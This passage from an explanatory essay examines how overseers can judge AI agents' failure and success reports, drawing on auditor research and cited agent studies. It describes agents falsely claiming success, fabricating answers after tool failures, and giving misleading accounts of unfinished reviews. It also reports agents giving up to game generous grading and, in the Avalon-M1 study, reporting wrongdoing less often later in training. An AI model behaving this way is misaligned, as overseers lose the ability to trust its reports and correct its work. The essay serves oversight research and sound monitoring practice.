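Finally, developers could cause false failure reports by rewarding admissions too generously. Suppose a grader gives one point for a finished task, 0.3 for an admission of failure and nothing for a failed attempt. An agent with a 20% chance of success would earn 0.2 points on average by trying and 0.3 by giving up immediately. An overseer would then learn little from the agent's failure reports about what it could do.

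### Do the lessons from auditors apply to agents?

Making reporting part of the messenger's job helped in the experiments with people. It also seems to help with agents, though the evidence concerns whether they report at all. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that none of the nine sets of instructions it examined specified what an agent should do when a tool fails. Adding one sentence that named a failure state reduced dishonest answers about tenfold. This takes almost no effort, and the agent's answer then contains a fixed marker that software can search for. Nobody seems to have tested whether overseers take a failure report more seriously when the agent has instructions to make it.

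Developers can also train agents to report through a separate channel. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. This reduced undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%. Misbehaving is different from failing at a task, but a separate report might help with both because an overseer is less likely to overlook it.

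The idea of partnership is harder to apply to AI agents, because an auditor usually has to earn a reputation as a partner over several projects, whereas an agent can adopt a friendly tone in its first message, whether or not its work is any good. A report that proposes a next step may well be easier to accept than a bare refusal, but an overseer should not treat an agent's manner as evidence that its report is accurate.

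A second opinion helped in one of the Dutch cases, but two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. What the second model looks at also matters. Advani had five models judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with a full description of the task. They tended to judge a task complete when the agent's closing message was confident.

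A second agent can still help with a narrower job. When Cheng and colleagues had one agent plan and another carry out the plan, the share of impossible tasks that agents wrongly continued fell from 54.6% to 17.5% on average. But Smyth and colleagues found that requiring agents to delegate work to others increased the number of complete reviews without making the reports on incomplete ones more honest.

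All eleven Dutch auditors took their concerns to someone higher up. An agent usually reports only to the person who assigned the task, who may also be the most eager to see it finished. An organisation could send serious failure reports to somebody else as well, as the insurance subsidiary's audit procedures did. But the experiments on Avalon-M1 below show that an agent may not use such a route just because it exists.

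### How is an agent's record different from an auditor's?

An agent's record is less lasting than an auditor's reputation because it belongs to a particular version of a model. When a developer replaces the model, the old record may be a poor guide, even if the product keeps its name. An agent's record also depends on its instructions and tasks. In the customer-service tests that Advani analysed, agents falsely claimed success in 47% of failed retail runs but only 3% of failed telecom runs. The simulated customer in the telecom tests could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims. But Advani had only one set of tests with such a check, so something else about the telecom tasks may explain the difference.

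One overseer may receive thousands of failure reports, far more than any manager receives from an auditor. If the first invented agent did 1,000 tasks a day and each failure report took ten minutes to consider, each day's 164 reports would take about 27 hours. But the number of reports is also an advantage. Copies of the same model make the same kinds of reports to everyone who uses it, so an organisation can collect in a week the kind of record that would take an auditor a whole career.

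### What should an overseer do?

The most useful change is to keep separate records for failure reports and success reports. The AppWorld table above is a good format, repeated for each model version and type of task. An overseer can fill it in by checking a random sample of each kind of report. Checking only doubtful reports would make the agent look worse than it is.

Checking an agent's reports takes work, especially reports of failure, because somebody may have to attempt the task again to find out whether it was possible. But a fairly small sample is still informative. If an overseer checks 50 randomly chosen failure reports and finds them all true, the real share of false ones is probably below 6%. The overseer has to check a new sample whenever the model changes.

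When a failure report is serious, the overseer should write down what they decided and why. "Serious" should be defined in advance, for example as any failure that affects customers, security or work that nobody can undo. A written decision makes it harder to leave a report unresolved and lets somebody else check the reasoning later. The Phoenix executives never made one. Two sentences are enough: "Continue without the payment test, because the supplier is running it on Monday. Stop if it fails." Nobody has tested whether writing decisions down reduces the deaf effect. Overseers who had to do it for every minor failure would probably develop the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

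Before deciding, the overseer can question the agent. When Xu and colleagues put their questions directly to the agents, the agents scored 93.6%, compared with 52.0% for a reader who had only the reports. An overseer won't do quite so well, because the researchers based their questions on the full record and so knew what to ask. But it takes only a minute to ask what the agent tried, what it did not check and what could still go wrong.

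It is better to check the result than to rely on the agent's answers, because an agent that made up a reason may repeat it when questioned. An overseer can check whether the file exists, whether the order appears in the database, or whether the test fails when somebody else runs it. When there are too many reports to check by hand, software can choose which ones a person should see. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Advani trained a simpler program on customer-service runs. When it flagged a tenth of all runs, it found 72% of the false successes, but half of the runs it flagged were sound.

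These tools are designed to catch exaggeration, so they help most with success reports. An overseer with only an hour for checking should spend most of it on success reports. In the first invented example, checking 100 success reports would uncover about 18 hidden failures, while checking 100 failure reports would uncover about 9 tasks that were actually sound.

Finally, work that depends on a failed task should stop until somebody answers the failure report. In two of the Dutch cases, a manager kept the auditor's concerns pending by not responding. If work stops by default, an overseer who wants to continue has to read the report and decide. Stopping early can also save money. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, an agent needed a payment tool that was missing, and stopping early cost less than a tenth as much as carrying on until the task failed.

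The rule will also hold up sound work when a failure report is false. In the first invented example, it would correctly stop 150 tasks and needlessly stop 14, so it is worthwhile if carrying on with a failed task does at least a tenth as much harm as delaying a sound one. With the easy tasks, where false failure reports outnumber true ones by two to one, carrying on would have to do at least twice as much harm as a delay. For a quick task that the agent can safely repeat, it makes more sense to let the agent try again once or twice before it stops and waits for a person.

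### What happens if honest reports are ignored or marked down?

An auditor who loses a job for reporting bad news may never do it again, as one of Keil's auditors vowed. An AI agent does not learn that lesson from one overseer who ignores its report, unless it remembers the exchange or a developer uses the overseer's response in training. Giving honest reports poor ratings is more dangerous, because developers may use those ratings to train the next version.

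Smyth and colleagues suggest that this may already have happened. Training will discourage models from admitting gaps if graders prefer reports that claim a complete review. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Rewarding models for admitting that they can't do a task may do little to make them admit that they left a tedious one unfinished.

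Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, offer a rare view of how reporting changes during training. They trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents, in which all agents received the same reward for the team's result. They then tested ten versions of the model, saved at different stages of training, in three invented situations where agents could report a problem to people outside the team. They ran each version 30 times in each situation.

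| Situation | Who the agents could tell | Reporting at training step 50 | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chance to take control from a human committee | An independent inspector or the committee | All runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Other agents planning a cyberattack to pass a test | The evaluations team | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150 |
| Pressure to sign a doctored safety report | A regulator | 68% of agents | 36–38% at steps 165–170, and 53% at step 200 |

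The agents still behaved well in other respects. None took control or joined the attack, at least 99% refused to sign the safety report, and they generally still recognised that something was wrong. An overseer who checked only for harmful actions would have noticed no change, even though people were hearing about far fewer problems.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the team, but they did not isolate the cause. The safety-report results fit this explanation poorly, because reporting recovered to 68% by step 190 under the same training. The results do show that giving agents someone to tell does not ensure that they keep reporting. However, the situations involved wrongdoing rather than failed tasks, so the results do not show that agents would become less willing to admit their own failures.

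If training did discourage agents from admitting failure, an overseer could easily mistake the drop in failure reports for progress. Suppose the first invented agent began to admit only 20% of its failures instead of 50%. It would report 74 failures per 1,000 tasks instead of 164, although it was failing just as often. 81% of those reports would still be correct, but the number of hidden failures would rise from 150 to 240, and the overseer could discover this only by checking the success reports.

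Yang and colleagues recommend that graders score a report's accuracy separately from the work it describes. To test a grader, they would give it an overstated, an accurate and a needlessly cautious report on the same work. All three should get the same score for the work, and the accurate report should get the best score for reporting. The cautious report is important because a grader that penalised only false claims of success would encourage agents to withhold real achievements or report failures that did not happen. Overseers would then have a good reason to discount failure reports.
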